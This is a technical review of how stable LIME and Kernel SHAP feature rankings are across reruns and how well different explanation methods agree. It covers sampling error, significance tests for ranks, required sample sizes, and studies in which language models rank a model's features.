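LIME's weights can also add noise. *GLIME* (2023) reports that at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME is clearly more stable without its weights and slightly more stable without its penalty. At bandwidths of 1 and 5, removing either makes little difference. The instability at small bandwidths probably arises because the weights are so uneven. With four binned features and a bandwidth of 0.5, 5,000 samples are equivalent to only about 240 equally weighted ones. At 1.5, the default bandwidth for four features, they are equivalent to about 4,800, so the simple formula is a fair approximation.

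### Where Kernel SHAP's noise comes from

Kernel SHAP's randomness comes from the coalitions it evaluates and the background rows it draws. With ten features or fewer, the software can evaluate every coalition, so only the background rows vary. With more features, the error from sampling coalitions shrinks with sample size much as LIME's does. *Improving KernelSHAP* shows that the variance of an unbiased version of the estimator falls as 1/n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) measured the same rate in an example and found the normal approximation very accurate with only 256 samples.

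When background rows are sampled but every coalition is evaluated, the only random part of a feature's importance in a linear model is that feature's own background average. A dominant feature therefore adds no noise to the importance of the others. It can add noise in models where it interacts with them.

Suppose an input is one standard deviation above average on both B and C, so their true contributions are 1 and 0.8. With 100 background rows, the errors are 0.10 and 0.08, and the two features swap in about 6% of runs. With 1,600 rows, the errors are a quarter as large and a swap is almost impossible.

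What varies between runs has a large effect on how stable SHAP looks. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) used the same background dataset throughout and ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset. On two of their four datasets, SHAP's importances for a random forest were identical across runs to within rounding. Drawing new background rows for each run would probably produce more variation.

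### Close features swap wherever they rank

Conti and colleagues measure how far the scores of two neighbouring features overlap across runs. Their distance is 0 if the two distributions of scores are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it is

distance = [2Φ(z) − 1] / Φ(z), with z = gap / 2σ

The distance between B and C is 0.51 with 500 samples and 0.91 with 5,000. An analyst can pick a threshold and report the largest k for which the top k features are all at least that far apart.

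In experiments, low-ranked features generally overlapped more than high-ranked ones. In synthetic data with known importances between 0 and 0.4, adding features without widening that range crowded them closer together and reduced the number of reliable ranks. This is a particular problem for wide tables, since a model with 50 features is likely to have many with nearly equal importances.

Position in the ranking matters only because the gaps between weights tend to be smaller lower down. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 20 times on the same input, with 1,000 samples per run, and compared the top-k sets between runs using the Jaccard score. (Gaudel and colleagues use the same name for a different method of stabilising LIME.) The table shows three of their cases.

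| k | Random forest, breast cancer data | Test function | Neural network, sepsis data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

In the breast cancer case, the same two features ranked first and second in every run but often swapped places, so the leading feature matched in only 61% of pairs of runs. The set of top three features also never changed. An analyst who looked only at top-one agreement would conclude that the explanation was much less stable than it was.

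The test function is a formula with five inputs, so its slopes are easy to calculate. At the point Zhou and colleagues chose, the slopes are 18 for the third input, 11.3 for the second, 10.9 for the first, 5.2 for the fourth and 5.0 for the fifth. The Jaccard score drops at k = 2 and k = 4, where the cut falls between two nearly equal slopes, and returns to 1 at k = 3 and k = 5. Zhou and colleagues list the first input ahead of the second, although the second has the larger slope. This doesn't affect the scores, which measure how well runs agree with each other, not with a correct order.

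The sepsis model is a neural network that reads 25 measurements at 24 points in time, so LIME has 600 features to rank. With only 1,000 samples, even the top feature usually changed. No part of that ranking was reliable, which shows that noise can affect major features as well as minor ones.

### Repeated SHAP runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how Kernel SHAP's rankings change between runs. They used four tabular datasets:

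- German Credit, with 16 features in their version
- Diabetes, with eight
- ACS Income, which is American census data, with eight
- Give Me Some Credit, with ten

They trained five kinds of model on each dataset, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test input five times, drawing a new background sample of 100 rows each time.

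To judge whether two SHAP runs differed a lot, the researchers compared their Jaccard distance and rank-biased overlap with reference bands from a Mallows model, which generates random variations on one order of the features. Each pair of features that is reversed multiplies a variation's probability by q, so q = 0 gives identical rankings and q = 1 gives completely random ones. They set q to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, simulated 20,000 pairs of rankings for each, and used the average distances as the reference band. A pair of runs counts as exceeding the band if its distance is above the lowest of the three averages.

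This is a much stricter standard than the chance level, because the simulated rankings are already similar. It also depends on the results, since the researchers chose values around 0.4 to match the variation they were seeing. The bands are useful for comparing datasets or models, but they can't show how much instability is acceptable.

When background rows were drawn at random for the FT-Transformer on German Credit, the top feature differed in 4.4% of run pairs. Disagreement was much more common further down the ranking. The middle column of the next table shows how often the top-k Jaccard distance exceeded its band, averaged over four ways of choosing the background rows. The last column is calculated from the middle one.

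| k | Pairs above the reference band | Highest possible mean feature agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 25.9% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 35.8% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 45.7% | 0.91 |

The middle column counts every change in the set equally, which makes the decline in stability look steep. Jaccard distance can take only a few values at each k. At k = 5, the smallest nonzero distance is 0.33, when the two sets share four features. All the thresholds were below the smallest possible change, so replacing one feature counts as much as replacing all five.

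Feature agreement measures the share of the top k features that stayed. If every changed set at k = 5 had just one replacement, 45.7% of pairs would score 0.80 and the rest would score 1, for an average of 0.91. The same assumption gives an average of 0.93 at k = 2. The reported percentages are therefore compatible with feature agreement that hardly falls as k grows. Agreement could be lower, since some sets may have changed by more than one feature.

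A larger top-k set also has more ways to change, so some increase with k is likely even if the lower-ranked features are no noisier. The 4.4% for the leading feature isn't strictly comparable with the averages for larger k, because it comes from random backgrounds alone. Those averages cover four methods, including K-means, which varies much less between runs and probably lowers them.

Rankings changed even when the importances barely moved. The researchers also measured the straight-line distance between the two lists of importances and compared it with a separate random reference. In the main comparisons, the share of pairs whose distance exceeded that reference rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

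The German Credit applicant whose top three features were completely different in two runs is an extreme case. Across five runs, no feature was in her top three more than three times, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant, three features were each in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### When the leading feature changes too

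Give Me Some Credit is a clear exception to the idea that the first feature is safe. These are the results for the FT-Transformer with random backgrounds:

| Dataset | Test inputs | Leader changes at least once in five runs | Leader differs between two runs | Top-three set differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
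| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

On the first two datasets, most changes in the top three don't change which feature ranks first. On Give Me Some Credit, the top-ranked feature is almost as unstable as the whole top-three set. CTE, which selects background rows to represent the training data more closely, reduced the 42.9% only to 32.0%.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that many predictions on this dataset have several features of similar importance, so a small fluctuation can change which one ranks first. This fits the data, since only 6.7% of the borrowers had serious payment problems. Many predicted risks are therefore probably close to the average, which leaves little difference to divide among the features. But the researchers report importances averaged over many inputs, not the gap between the top two features for each input, so they haven't tested this explanation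 directly.

Confident predictions, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, usually had more stable feature rankings than those near 0.5, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were sometimes less stable.

The top-ranked feature also varied between runs on a much wider table, a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where SHAP kept ten features per explanation. With random backgrounds, the top feature differed in 36.0% of run pairs for the FT-Transformer and 37.9% for a simpler neural network. In all the settings tested, roughly four out of five pairs had different sets of top three features.

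Larger background samples reduce disagreement about the top features. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the background error to about a quarter, so the remaining 19% must involve features whose weights were very close to begin with. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced disagreement to zero after rounding. The software evaluates all 256 coalitions of the eight features, so no randomness remains when it uses the full background.

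On German Credit, some disagreement remained even with all 790 training rows as background. For both neural networks, 9–13% of pairs still exceeded the top-three band under the three methods other than K-means. The researchers evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions of the dataset's 16 features, and adding background rows can't remove the noise from that sampling.

A small fixed summary of the training data may take less computation, but it can produce the same wrong ranking every time. K-means replaces the background with cluster centres, which vary little between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, its top-three sets for the decision tree exceeded the reference band in 89% of comparisons with explanations that used the full training data, compared with 6% for random rows. K-means is stable partly because it measures importance against a different background, so its stability isn't evidence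 that the order is right.

Retraining the model can also make reruns differ. When Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed instead of the background, German Credit and Diabetes generally showed more disagreement, and the two larger datasets showed less. A ranking that changes after retraining may be correct, because the new model may use different features.

### Testing whether a rank is reliable

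An analyst with one explanation can estimate its sampling error and test which ranks would stay the same under a new random sample. For a linear surrogate, standard regression formulas give the error of each coefficient. *Improving KernelSHAP* estimates this error for Kernel SHAP by computing several explanations from smaller samples during the same run and measuring how much they vary.

Goldwasser and Hooker use these errors to test the ranking from the top down. They first test whether the top feature's true importance is larger than that of every other feature. If it is, they compare the second feature with all those below it, and they continue down the ranking until they reach a rank they can't confirm. If they confirm the first K ranks, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most a chosen level α.

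The analyst picks the feature with the highest score, and a feature is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. The test corrects for this by calculating each probability given that the feature ranked first. It doesn't need the usual correction for multiple comparisons, which would make real differences harder to detect.

When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test becomes a simple rule. At α = 0.05, the analyst accepts the order if

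gap / √(first error² + second error²) > 1.96

In the four-feature model with 5,000 samples, the gap between B and C is 0.20 and the combined error is 0.10, so the ratio is 2.0, which barely passes the test. Because the measured gap varies between runs, B's place would pass only about half the time, even though B ranks above C in 97.7% of runs. A rank that fails the test may still be correct, because passing requires strong evidence for the order, not just evidence that it is the more likely one.

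A second test checks only whether the right K features are in the top-K set. It compares each feature in the set with each feature outside it and ignores the order within the set. This test corresponds to feature agreement, and the test of order corresponds to rank agreement, so an analyst can choose the one that matches the score in use.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried both tests on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input. They treated the most common ranking as correct. The error rate did not exceed α on any input, for either Kernel SHAP or a simpler Shapley estimator. This is reassuring because the theory assumes errors of different features are independent, which isn't strictly true of Kernel SHAP.

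On German Credit, the test confirmed few ranks. For more than a quarter of the inputs, it couldn't confirm even the first feature at α = 0.05. Raising α to 0.2 increased the median number of confirmed ranks from one to two, and the maximum was six. People who read the first 5 to 10 features of such an explanation would usually be reading an order that the sampling doesn't support.

### Choosing the number of samples

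The same reasoning shows how many samples a given gap requires. Goldwasser and Hooker use

samples = (1.96 / gap)² × (sum of the two features' variances per sample)

For B and C, each variance is about 25, so the formula gives (1.96/0.20)² × 50, or about 4,800 samples. They suggest adding about 10% to avoid narrowly missing the target. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. A gap of 0.05 would require about 77,000 samples, and an exact tie would require infinitely many.

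Adding samples and repeating the ordinary test until it passes raises the error rate, because each repeat is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP, which uses Kernel SHAP, keeps all its samples and applies a stricter test that stays valid however often the analyst checks. StableSHAP, which uses the simpler estimator, discards the samples for two features whose order is unresolved and draws a larger set for them.

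StableSHAP uses most of its samples where the ranking is close. For one person in the Adult Income data, marital status led by a wide margin and needed only the first 100 samples. The features that could fill the next few places got many more, while those near the bottom got few.

Confirming the order of the top five features was much harder than confirming which features belonged in the top five. Across five datasets and two error rates, SPRT-SHAP confirmed the top-five set in all ten settings, but in nine of them it failed to confirm the full order within its sample limit.

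Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME for the version of LIME that selects features one at a time with the lasso. At each step, the lasso adds the feature most strongly correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. S-LIME compares the two best candidates and estimates whether the same one would win with fresh samples. If the evidence is too weak, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again:

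new sample size = current sample size × (required z-score / observed z-score)²

The procedure's z-score allows for random error in both the current run and the repeat, because the aim is for two runs to agree. For B and C, with a measured gap of 0.20 and α = 0.05, the procedure needs about 7,000 samples. A limit on the sample size stops it from running indefinitely when two features are equally important.

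With a limit of 10,000 samples, S-LIME raised the Jaccard score for the breast cancer case to 1.00 at k = 1 to 4 and 0.85 at k = 5. The remaining disagreement came from two features with nearly the same local effect. On the sepsis case in the table, with a limit of 100,000, the score was 1.00 at every k except k = 4, where it was 0.89. These scores are much higher than the previous 0.25 to 0.37, though S-LIME may need up to a hundred times as many model runs.

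Another option is to accept that near-ties don't matter. *SHAP@k* (2023), which draws on confidence intervals for SHAP values, aims for a top-k set that is approximately correct with high probability. Goldwasser and Hooker object that this kind of guarantee allows a wrong feature into the set if its importance is within a set tolerance of the right one. That seems a reasonable compromise for someone who wants to know what drove a prediction, since it makes little difference whether a feature with an importance of 0.081 or one with 0.080 takes the last place on the list.

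None of these methods can correct an order that is wrong for reasons other than random sampling, such as the way LIME bins feature values. More samples would only make the wrong order more consistent, and it would eventually pass a significance test.

### Rerunning LIME compared with changing a feature

Sampling noise can be larger than the effect a researcher is trying to measure. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how much an explanation changes when age bands replace exact ages. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult Income data and kept it fixed, then rounded each person's age to the middle of its band before passing it to the model, using three, five or ten bands. Patel used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain predictions for the same 120 people each time, with 12 features and LIME's own binning turned off.

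As a control, Patel reran both methods with the original ages and a different random seed. The table gives the median Spearman correlation between the two rankings being compared.

| Comparison | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Same ages, different random seed | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| Exact ages against age bands, lowest of six versions | 0.979 | 0.986 |

For LIME, rerunning the explanation changed the order of the features more than rounding the ages did. Without the reruns as a control, a reader could easily have blamed the age bands for differences no larger than those between two ordinary runs. For Kernel SHAP, the coarsest age bands changed the order more than a rerun did.

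However, age bands don't make LIME more stable. Patel used the same random seed for the exact and rounded ages, so both explanations used the same perturbed inputs and most of the sampling noise cancelled out. Someone who ran LIME once with exact ages and once with rounded ages, using different seeds, would see the combined effect of rounding and random sampling.

The top of the list hardly changed. In all six versions, the median overlap between the top-one, top-three and top-five sets was 1.00 for both methods. The top-three sets also had a median overlap of 1.00 when Patel changed only the seed, so much of LIME's reordering must have been below the top three. A median of 1.00 means only that at least half of the comparisons had identical sets, so the sets could still have differed in a sizeable minority.

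LIME's surrogates had a median R² of about 0.54 in this study, so they typically left nearly half the variation in the forest's output unexplained. That unexplained variation adds noise to every coefficient, as it does in the four-feature model.

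## What studies find as more features are counted

Random sampling makes an explanation method give different results from run to run. Two methods can disagree even without sampling error, because they may measure different things. In several studies, rank agreement between methods usually falls as k increases. Feature agreement falls in some comparisons and rises in others, and for a few pairs of methods it is still 1 at k = 10.

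### Six methods on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, which form 15 pairs. Two of them were LIME and Kernel SHAP. The other four use the model's gradients: Vanilla Gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. The researchers explained six kinds of model on four datasets:

- On COMPAS, with seven features, and German Credit, with 20, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees.
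- On AG News, a collection of news articles, they trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, to recognise four topics.
- On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, they used a pre-trained image classifier called ResNet-18.

They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, so sampling noise probably accounts for little of the disagreement.

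For the neural network on COMPAS, with k = 5, the pairs of methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other four measures. Random rankings would produce the same pattern. With seven features, random rankings average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.50 on pairwise rank agreement, but only 0.14 on rank agreement and 0 on Spearman correlation. If the signs were random too, sign agreement would average 0.36 and signed rank agreement 0.07. So the differences between the measures are not evidence that the methods agree on which features matter and disagree only on their order.

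The change in rank agreement with k is more informative, because the chance level stays at 1/7 for every k. Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement fell as k grew, so the methods matched less often at lower positions than at higher ones. Signed rank agreement also fell. Feature agreement was the exception, since it always reaches 1 when every feature is counted.

When the researchers compared the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the features, rank agreement was generally lower on German Credit than on COMPAS for both the logistic regression and the neural network. They suggest that a longer list can be ordered in more ways, which makes a match less likely. Chance alone could produce a large gap. A quarter of the features is about two on COMPAS and five on German Credit. If two methods agreed on the first feature and ordered the rest at random, their rank agreement over the top quarter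 would average 0.58 on COMPAS and 0.24 on German Credit. An appendix to the paper reports no drastic change in disagreement between 7 and 128 features.

The methods disagreed about as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate. But some of the agreement on logistic regression is guaranteed. The slopes for its features keep the same proportions at every input, so Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad must rank the features identically.

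Which methods are compared matters a great deal. On COMPAS, two pairs agreed strongly for every model, measure and value of k:

- Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad
- Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

Two methods that measure sensitivity each disagreed strongly with both of the methods that normally measure contribution. For the neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative Spearman correlation on several inputs, so they ranked the features in partly opposite orders on those inputs.

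People also find that some pairs of methods agree more than others. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of COMPAS explanations that included all seven features. Everyone who compared Vanilla Gradients with SmoothGrad said the two agreed to some extent, while everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients said they disagreed. Across all the pairs, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". That percentage doesn't show how common disagreement is in practice, because Krishna and colleagues chose the examples to cover a range of agreement.

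On AG News, with k = 11 and about 44 words in a typical text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement on more than 90% of the top features, but many of those features could still be in both top-k sets, at different positions. Vanilla Gradients and Gradient × Input, for example, had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

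Those two methods disagree strongly on COMPAS. A likely reason is that a column in a table can be zero, which removes its contribution however steep the slope is. The LSTM represents each word by 300 numbers, which are unlikely to all be close to zero, so multiplying by them probably changes the order of the words less.

In a comparison of feature agreement at k = 3, 7 and 11, the gradient methods agreed with one another more than with LIME or Kernel SHAP, and the gap was clearer at larger k. LIME's Spearman correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, while Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

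LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed best on photographs, where each feature was a segment of the image. Feature agreement was 0.95, rank agreement 0.85 and Spearman correlation 0.90. The segments came from maps that outline whole objects, so most images probably had only a few, which would make high feature agreement easy to reach. The rank agreement is stronger evidence, because random rankings of three segments would average only 0.33. Both methods also measure nearly the same thing here, which is how the output changes when a segment disappears. For single pixels, by contrast, the Spearman correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

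### Hospital records

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that two rankings can share their first feature and almost nothing else. They found this in models that used electronic medical records from a children's hospital in Brisbane to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. A second set of models, for adults at another Brisbane hospital, predicted whether a patient's condition would trigger an alert within eight hours.

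For each outcome, the researchers compared three feature rankings, based on the coefficients of a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, SHAP values for gradient-boosted trees, and Deep Taylor Decomposition for a neural network. Deep Taylor Decomposition passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. The researchers added up each method's explanations over all patients to get a global ranking.

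The table gives feature agreement at each k, counted from the top-five lists that Brankovic and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Rankings compared | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | SHAP and logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Readmission | SHAP and Deep Taylor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Readmission | Logistic regression and Deep Taylor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
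| Deterioration | SHAP and logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Deterioration | SHAP and Deep Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Deterioration | Logistic regression and Deep Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

For readmission, the number of previous hospital stays came first in all three rankings. SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition had no other feature in common, so their agreement at every k was the lowest possible for two rankings with the same top feature. No two of the three rankings had the same feature at any position after the first.

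The deterioration rankings don't follow this pattern. SHAP and the logistic regression both put length of stay first and blood oxygen second. Deep Taylor Decomposition put the patient's level of consciousness first, a feature in neither of the other top fives, and its agreement with both rankings rises with k. Different methods therefore can't be trusted to find the same leading feature, although the readmission results alone would suggest they can.

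The lists name ten different features for readmission and eleven for deterioration, so the chance level at k = 5 is at most 0.50 for readmission and 0.45 for deterioration. It is lower if the models had more features than these. The agreement of 0.60 between SHAP and the logistic regression is therefore better than chance, but several of the other scores may not be.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers coded the data. The logistic regression lists both the number of previous stays and its square. A decision tree gains nothing from the square, because any split on it is equivalent to a split on the original number. SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition each list a category of elective status, but one lists "not assigned" and the other "emergency". Grouping the categories would raise the number of features the two methods share from one to two.

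The larger problem is that every ranking comes from a different model. The boosted trees and the neural network may rely on different features, in which case both rankings could be correct. Brankovic and colleagues note that when features depend on each other, different models can pick different groups of them. Their results show that an analyst who changes both the model and the method should expect a different list, but they don't show how much of the change comes from the method.

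### The top ten features of tree models

Comparing explanations of the same model avoids this problem. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, trained a random forest on each of four medical and financial datasets and explained it with six methods. Kernel SHAP, Sampling SHAP and Tree SHAP estimate Shapley values, and Tree SHAP calculates them from the structure of the trees. Tree Interpreter follows the input down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at its splits. The other two methods were LIME and another kind of local surrogate.

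Ayad and colleagues compared the top ten features on every dataset. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | Methods compared | Shared in top ten | Average by chance | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 11 | LIME and Kernel SHAP | 9 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Heart disease | 13 | Tree Interpreter and the SHAP methods | 10 | 7.7 | 7 |
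| German Credit | 23 | The three SHAP methods | 10 | 4.3 | 0 |
| German Credit | 23 | LIME and the SHAP methods | 6 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Cervical cancer | 35 | Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP | 10 | 2.9 | 0 |

Adult Income has 11 features, so any two top-ten lists must share at least nine, and an overlap of nine tells us almost nothing about agreement. Kernel SHAP and Sampling SHAP had the same ten features, as did Tree SHAP and Tree Interpreter. Every other pair shared nine.

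The agreement between Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP on cervical cancer is much more impressive, because two random sets of ten from 35 features would match completely less than once in 180 million tries. The order also matched well in some comparisons. On heart disease, Kernel SHAP and Tree Interpreter ranked all ten features identically. On German Credit, the Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP rankings matched at seven of the ten positions, while random rankings would match at fewer than one on average.

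Most of these pairs estimate the same quantity for the same model, so they should agree. Their results show that Kernel SHAP's approximation was good enough to recover the top ten features, but they aren't independent evidence that those ten are the most important.

LIME's overlap of six features on German Credit is harder to judge. The published overlaps are whole numbers, which suggests each comes from a single pair of overall rankings. If so, a random ranking would share six or more features with the SHAP methods about 16% of the time. On the heart disease data, LIME also ordered the top features differently from all the other methods.

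Ayad and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on tests with 24 synthetic datasets of two features each. In half of the datasets, only the first feature determined the label, but LIME and the other local surrogate gave both features similar importance. They recommend avoiding both methods when a dataset contains irrelevant features. If LIME did the same on German Credit, its top ten would include unimportant features.

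This explanation is uncertain because it conflicts with the finding that LIME gives ignored features a coefficient of about zero, at least for linear models and with many samples. Some of the synthetic labels were also pure noise because half of them were flipped at random. Trees trained on these labels did use the second feature, so LIME correctly gave it some importance.

### Why agreement holds on some data and falls on other data

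Much of the difference in agreement between datasets comes from how many features they have. After correction for chance, LIME and Kernel SHAP agree more on German Credit (0.29) than on Adult Income (−0.10), even though they share only six of their top ten features on German Credit and nine on Adult Income.

Agreement between methods seems to depend more on whether they estimate the same quantity than on how many features the dataset has. The SHAP methods, which estimate the same quantity, agreed at large k on German Credit and cervical cancer, even though both datasets have many features. Methods that estimate different quantities disagreed on COMPAS, which has only seven.

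The effects of other properties of the data are harder to assess. Ayad and colleagues describe all the datasets except Adult Income as imbalanced, meaning that one outcome is much more common than the other. But Adult Income also has the fewest features and by far the most rows, so comparing the four datasets can't separate the effect of imbalance from the effects of feature count and row count.

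The size of the gaps in importance between features should also affect agreement, but none of these comparisons reports the gaps for its real datasets. The clearest evidence about near-ties comes from a study in which a language model did the ranking.

### Language models that rank another model's features

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (*In-Context Explainers*, 2023) asked GPT-4 to explain the predictions of a logistic regression. For each input, the prompt listed 16 small random changes to the features and each resulting change in the predicted class. They replaced the feature names with letters so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on general knowledge about income or age. In a guided version of the prompt, they told GPT-4 to rate each feature from 0 to 100 and build up the ranking one feature at a time.

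The reference was the order of the regression's coefficients. Kroeger and colleagues reported top-one agreement over 100 test inputs and the area under the agreement curve from k = 1 to k = 3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These are the results for the guided prompt. The baselines are for a ranking that gets the first feature right as often as GPT-4 did and orders the rest at random.

| Dataset | Features | Top-one agreement | Feature agreement, k = 1–3 | Baseline | Rank agreement, k = 1–3 | Baseline |
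|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.72 | 0.742 | 0.62 |
| Recidivism | 6 | 0.269 | 0.756 | 0.38 | 0.275 | 0.23 |
| Adult Income | 13 | 0.869 | 0.669 | 0.56 | 0.622 | 0.54 |

On a fourth dataset, about credit card defaults, top-one agreement was 0.918, feature agreement 0.646 and rank agreement 0.594.

On the Adult Income dataset, GPT-4 usually identified the most important feature but ranked the next ones poorly, which is a common pattern. Its feature agreement over the top three features was only 0.11 above the baseline, so it picked up some information about the second and third features, but not much.

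On the recidivism data, GPT-4 found the leading feature only 27% of the time, yet its average feature agreement was 0.756, twice the baseline. For the average to be that high, feature agreement at k = 2 and k = 3 must have been around 0.9, so GPT-4 usually found the right features but put them in the wrong order. Kroeger and colleagues explain that some features were nearly equal in importance and that GPT-4 tended to list these alphabetically. With the unguided prompt, top-one agreement was 0.011, far below the chance level of 0.17. Alphabetical ordering would explain that too, because it produces the same mistake on nearly every input.

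One of GPT-4's replies on the blood donation data shows how this happens. The correct order was A, C, B, D. GPT-4 wrote that the output changed when A, B or C moved in a particular direction, called all three strong influences, and answered A, B, C, D. It compared the directions of the changes but not their sizes.

How LIME compares with GPT-4 depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, LIME found the leading feature at least 99% of the time on all four datasets. With the same 16 samples that GPT-4 had, LIME scored about as well as GPT-4. More samples improved LIME but made GPT-4 worse, possibly because it has more trouble using long prompts. A later version of GPT-4 did better than the original, and current models may do better than both.

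Kroeger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 a few explanations from another method and asked for a new one in the same style. When the examples came from LIME, feature agreement on Adult Income, averaged over every k, was 0.909 and rank agreement was 0.632. This is a weak test of explanation because the reference ranking never changes, so GPT-4 could score well by copying one of the examples.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two credit-risk models, a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model, on 39,239 loans with 24 features. In one half of the study, they gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct feature ranking for an applicant and asked them to reproduce it. The LLMs almost always returned the right top-k set.

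When language models were not given the ranking, their agreement with the reference was generally low. Worked examples in the prompt helped with the logistic regression but not consistently with the boosted trees, whose features interact. Geng and colleagues conclude that lenders should keep using a formal method to rank features and use language models to put that ranking into words.

This task was harder than the one Kroeger and colleagues set. Geng and colleagues used contributions as the reference, so the correct ranking differed between applicants. A language model given one applicant and no perturbed inputs also has little evidence of how the credit model behaves, so it has to rely on what usually matters in lending. Its answer may therefore describe credit risk sensibly but be wrong about the credit model.

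### Where the curves agree and conflict

The first point of a feature agreement curve determines much of its shape. In a single comparison, if the two rankings have the same top feature, agreement is 1 at k = 1 and can only stay level or fall at k = 2. If their top features differ, agreement starts at 0 and can only stay level or rise. This is why agreement falls for the readmission rankings and rises for Deep Taylor Decomposition on patient deterioration.

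Rank agreement falls more consistently, but not always. For Kernel SHAP and Tree Interpreter on heart disease, it stayed at 1 through ten features. In the recidivism results, GPT-4's rank agreement over the first three features was almost the same as its top-one agreement, because the disagreement started at the first position. Similarly, in repeated runs of LIME and SHAP, agreement first drops sharply at whichever rank has a near-tie.

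Krishna and colleagues found that LIME agreed with the other methods better than most did, while Ayad and colleagues found that it often differed from them, probably because the two studies compared it with different methods. Four of the five other methods that Ayad and colleagues tested divide a prediction into contributions, so they form a natural majority. The methods that Krishna and colleagues tested were more evenly split between slopes and contributions. A method can therefore look like an outlier in one study and typical in another even if it ranks the features equally well in both.

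## What low agreement at larger k says about fidelity

A surrogate's top feature can match the reference's on nearly every input even when feature agreement at k = 5 is close to chance. The surrogate may misrepresent the model, but this pattern has three other common causes. The reference may measure a different quantity, random sampling may have shuffled the minor features, or those features may be so close in importance that their order hardly matters. An analyst can test for each of the four causes, and more than one can apply at once.

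### Four causes and how to test for them

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The reference measures another quantity | Recompute the reference as the quantity the surrogate estimates | Agreement rises |
| Sampling noise | Rerun with new random seeds and more samples | Runs disagree with each other, and agreement rises with more samples |
| Near-equal minor features | Score by importance instead of rank | The surrogate's top k is nearly as important as the reference's |
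| The surrogate misrepresents the model | Change the disputed features and run the model | The output moves as the reference predicts, not as the surrogate does |

Two rankings based on different quantities can agree on the leading feature but order everything below it differently. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *φ-Table* using California Housing, a dataset of house values. They trained a random forest on it, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, and fitted a linear surrogate to the forest's outputs using the top five features.

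| Feature | SHAP importance | Rank by SHAP | Surrogate coefficient | Rank by coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 1 | 0.780 | 1 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | 2 | −0.028 | 5 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | 3 | −0.609 | 2 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | 4 | −0.574 | 3 |
| House age | 0.081 | 5 | 0.146 | 4 |

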